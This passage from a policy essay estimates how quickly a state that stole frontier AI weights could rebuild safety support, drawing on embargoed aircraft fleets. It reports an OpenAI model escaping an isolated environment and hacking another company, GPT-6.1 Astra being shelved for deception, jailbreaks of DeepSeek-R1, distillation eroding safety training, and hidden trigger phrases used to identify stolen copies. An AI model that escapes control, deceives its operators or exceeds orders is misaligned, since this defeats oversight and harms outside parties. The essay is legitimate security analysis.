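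Prior experience can make up for much of that. Atlas rebuilt its first Mirage in three years because it had been building aircraft for two decades. China Unicom retrained the full-size DeepSeek-R1 within about two months of DeepSeek's paper on it. A laboratory that has trained large models already has the software and people to retrain a stolen one. Its first task might be to make the model run well on different chips.

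Iran lost the American technicians who knew its aircraft, but kept many mechanics who had worked beside them. A state that stole an AI model would start with nobody who had worked on it. This handicap would be limited, because skills transfer more easily between language models than between jet engines. Several teams repaired DeepSeek's models with standard methods and no help from DeepSeek. The state would still lack knowledge of the stolen model's history, such as which faults the developer had tried and failed to remove. It could recruit the developer's former employees, as China recruited engineers from the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

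The third finding, that **outside partners** are valuable, also applies here, and the developer itself could become an unwilling partner. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A state that stole a model could use the same kind of access to make it safer, by asking the developer's newest public model to write refusals or grade the stolen model's answers. The developer could close the accounts it detected, but the state would keep the answers it had already collected.

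Hostile distillation seems to copy a model's abilities more readily than its safety limits. Research suggests that it can erode safety training, according to Just Security. This is probably partly because the firms chose to collect examples of useful work rather than refusals.

**The gap between repair and original design** also applies to AI. Embargoed states learned to overhaul engines but not to design modern ones, and a thief could similarly repair faults that existing tests measure long before it could discover new faults and invent tests for them. But two causes of the gap largely disappear with software. In South Africa, a few hundred engines were too few to justify the cost of a factory, whereas a thief that repairs one copy of a model can replace all the others at almost no cost. Testing is also faster. In Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, each trial on a small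 model took about half an hour, while a fighter engine has to survive hundreds of hours of use.

Tacit knowledge remains an obstacle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants to approach the standard of aviation and nuclear power, but acknowledges that this is difficult because each new level of ability brings unfamiliar complexity. A state that steals a model cannot simply copy a sound safety argument if the developers are still working out what one looks like.

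The embargo cases are least useful for understanding decay, because model weights do not wear out. Keeping a model safe still takes continuing work, because its users give it new tasks and outsiders find new ways to attack it.

A stolen model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe techniques that improve a finished model's results, including better prompts and software that lets it use tools. Safeguards that were adequate in the first month could therefore be too weak a year later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that the Astra model had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability when given the right tools and access, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI reached this conclusion after additional tests. A thief that skipped such tests might discover the ability only when the model used it.

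### The case for recovery within months

Safety support is easier for a state with a stolen model than for a company with customers. OpenAI has to protect its models against misuse by the public, but a state could restrict a stolen model to a few hundred vetted officials. It would then need few of the filters that stop strangers from getting dangerous help. It could also concentrate on one fixed model, while a developer has to keep testing new ones.

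Computing power should not hold up the repairs. Anthropic's week-long search for ways to make two mid-sized open models safer took about 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. If Anthropic's GPUs were about as fast as H100s:

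16,000 GPU-hours ÷ 81,000 chips ≈ 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes

No real project could divide its work that neatly among so many chips. But even if a frontier model needed a thousand times as much computing, Horinger could supply it in just over eight days.

AI agents could also replace some of the missing researchers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent came close to matching Anthropic's own safety training in about 60 hours, but it used tests and equipment that a thief would lack. That result is the best evidence that a state could recover quickly, at least from known faults.

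Two published scenarios also assume a thief could move quickly. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, China steals the weights of a fictional American model called Agent-2. In a later story, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the Chinese government orders its hackers to steal the same model, and a Chinese laboratory more than six months behind the frontier then quickly changes its plans. These stories are informed guesses about what a thief would do with a model's abilities, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast the thief could make the model safe.

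### The case for recovery taking years

The best argument for a slow recovery is that the developers have not solved the problem themselves. OpenAI had experienced staff, private tests and full records of how it had trained its models when they hacked another company in July 2026. It still paused some of its most advanced training, and when eWeek reported on its new controls, OpenAI had not said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume.

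The incident also casts doubt on the simplest plan for a state that steals a model, which is to lock it in a closed network. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. A truly disconnected network would be safer than the one that failed, but it would also prevent some uses a state might steal a model for, such as breaking into foreign computers.

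Monitoring requires software and people who decide which actions should raise an alarm, investigate each alarm, and have the authority to stop the work. OpenAI, an experienced developer, took up to four months to strengthen its safeguards, including monitoring, and had done so by November. A state building its first monitoring team would probably need longer.

Relying on AI agents could also produce the misleading safety case that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. The risk is greater for a state that stole the model, because it would have fewer people able to spot a bad result and no developer to ask.

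Still, some of the developers' difficulties would not apply to a thief. OpenAI struggles partly because it keeps making more capable models, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than its predecessors, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A thief who took an older, already released model would face a better-understood problem. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore strong evidence that rebuilding safety support would be hard for the newest stolen models, but weaker evidence for older ones.

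The two cases mostly concern different tasks, so both can be right. The ranges below are rough judgements that assume the state wants to do the work.

| Task | State with leading laboratories | State without them |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model for vetted users, with full records of what it does | Weeks | 1–6 months |
| Repair faults that existing tests measure | 1–3 months | 6 months to 2 years |
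| Monitor the model and handle incidents routinely | 6–12 months | 2–4 years |
| Find and repair new kinds of fault | Years | Perhaps never |

The second row's estimate is based mainly on the repairs to DeepSeek-R1, and the third row's on OpenAI's four months. The times are longer for a state without laboratories because it would have to recruit or train most of its specialists. The last row's estimate is the least certain. AI agents that could reliably discover new faults would help a thief as well as a developer, and would shorten that time dramatically.

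### A state with leading laboratories

China is the clearest example of a state that could do most of this work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, drew attention in June 2026 for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long tasks that involve using tools. People who can build such a model can also retrain a stolen one.

Chinese safety work looks weaker than Chinese engineering. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The paper also cites CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which found that one version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a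 common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An independent review in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than American models did.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories and used the figures to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had a reason to choose unflattering ones. The laboratories may also have run safety tests without publishing them. But the gap CAISI found is too large for these objections to explain, and it is consistent with the result that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got from the original R1.

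It is less clear how much the gap reflects ability. Huawei and China Unicom both made R1 refuse more often within months, so the original R1's weakness seems to reflect DeepSeek's priorities more than a lack of skill in China, at least for simple refusals. China's ability to find subtler faults, such as deception during long tasks, is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic reports that a growing number of Chinese researchers are concerned about AI safety.

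China's shortage of computing power would matter more after the repairs than during them. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together, these chips equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. China's total is higher because it also has older Huawei chips and Nvidia chips.

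More chips are coming, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A state short of chips has to choose between running more copies of a stolen model and monitoring the copies it already has. If monitoring took a tenth of its capacity, a state able to run 10,000 copies would have to give up 1,000 of them. It could manage with the remaining 9,000, but a military or intelligence agency in a hurry might resent the loss.

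### A state without leading laboratories

A state without leading laboratories could still run a stolen model. The retrained version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University released needs at least eight servers, which almost any government could afford, although a stolen frontier model might be much larger. Understanding and correcting the model's behavior would be harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it. The same is true of most safety methods. Such a state could therefore use the model's abilities almost as soon as China could, but would be years behind China in controlling them.

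A state that stole a model could look for a partner, as South Africa did. A state with better laboratories might supply engineers or filters, or sell a stolen model it had already repaired. Banerjee mentions a possible price of more than $100 million for stolen weights, although he doubts they would be worth much if open models are only a few months behind. The seller would then have a foreign customer that relied on it for support, as South Africa's industry did after it sold Cheetahs to Ecuador.

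A weaker state also has a good reason not to steal a model, because anyone can download the same open models, along with their documentation and other people's published repairs. Theft makes most sense for a state that needs an ability no open model has, such as the most advanced hacking. A lack of safety support would also be most dangerous in a model with such an ability.

### Would a state thief want to rebuild it?

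A state that could rebuild safety support for a stolen model might still choose not to pay for it. Iran, for example, spent its money on missiles instead of restoring its air force, partly because missiles needed less support. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* predicts that China would use stolen models for military purposes, and warns that they could also help it hack American infrastructure and speed up its own AI research. For all of these uses, a model's capability matters most. A thief would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

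Time pressure would strengthen the temptation to skip safety work. If a stolen model puts a state six months ahead of what it could have built itself, spending three months on safety before using the model would lose half of that lead. Anthropic makes a related argument about legitimate developers, warning that a close race between American and Chinese companies would push both to release models without prudent safety measures. The pressure it describes is real, although Anthropic is one of the competitors and has an interest in its conclusion that the United States should build a larger lead.

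The counter-argument is that a state needs a model it can control. A military would not want a model that lies to its operators or exceeds its orders, and those faults led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A thief has another reason for caution, which is to keep the theft secret. If its stolen model broke out and attacked a foreign company, as an OpenAI model did, investigators might recognise it. Banerjee notes that a developer could also train a hidden response to a secret phrase into its model, which would let it identify a stolen copy. A wary intelligence service would want to look for such traps before relying on the model, which takes some of the same skills as safety testing.

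This argument is convincing only for protections that serve the state itself, and gives it little reason to protect foreigners from the model.

The choice also depends on how the state uses the model. A state could sensibly skip most of the support for a short hacking task in which an expert checks each step. Such a task resembles a missile launch, since the model has to behave only briefly. Using the model for months of AI research, with wide access to the state's computers, is more like operating a fighter fleet, because small faults have time to build up and the work depends on continuous support. Skipping the support then would put the state's own systems at serious risk, and the state might not realise this until something went wrong.

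Even a state that understood the risk would need someone with the authority to halt the project. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company making such decisions alone. In a state that stole a model, the agency that ordered the theft might also decide whether the model was safe to use. To delay its use, officials would have to tell their government that a model stolen at great risk was not ready, while rivals were already using something similar. They might keep quiet, as Dadpay says people did in Iran's missile programme, where nobody dared to question its weak point.
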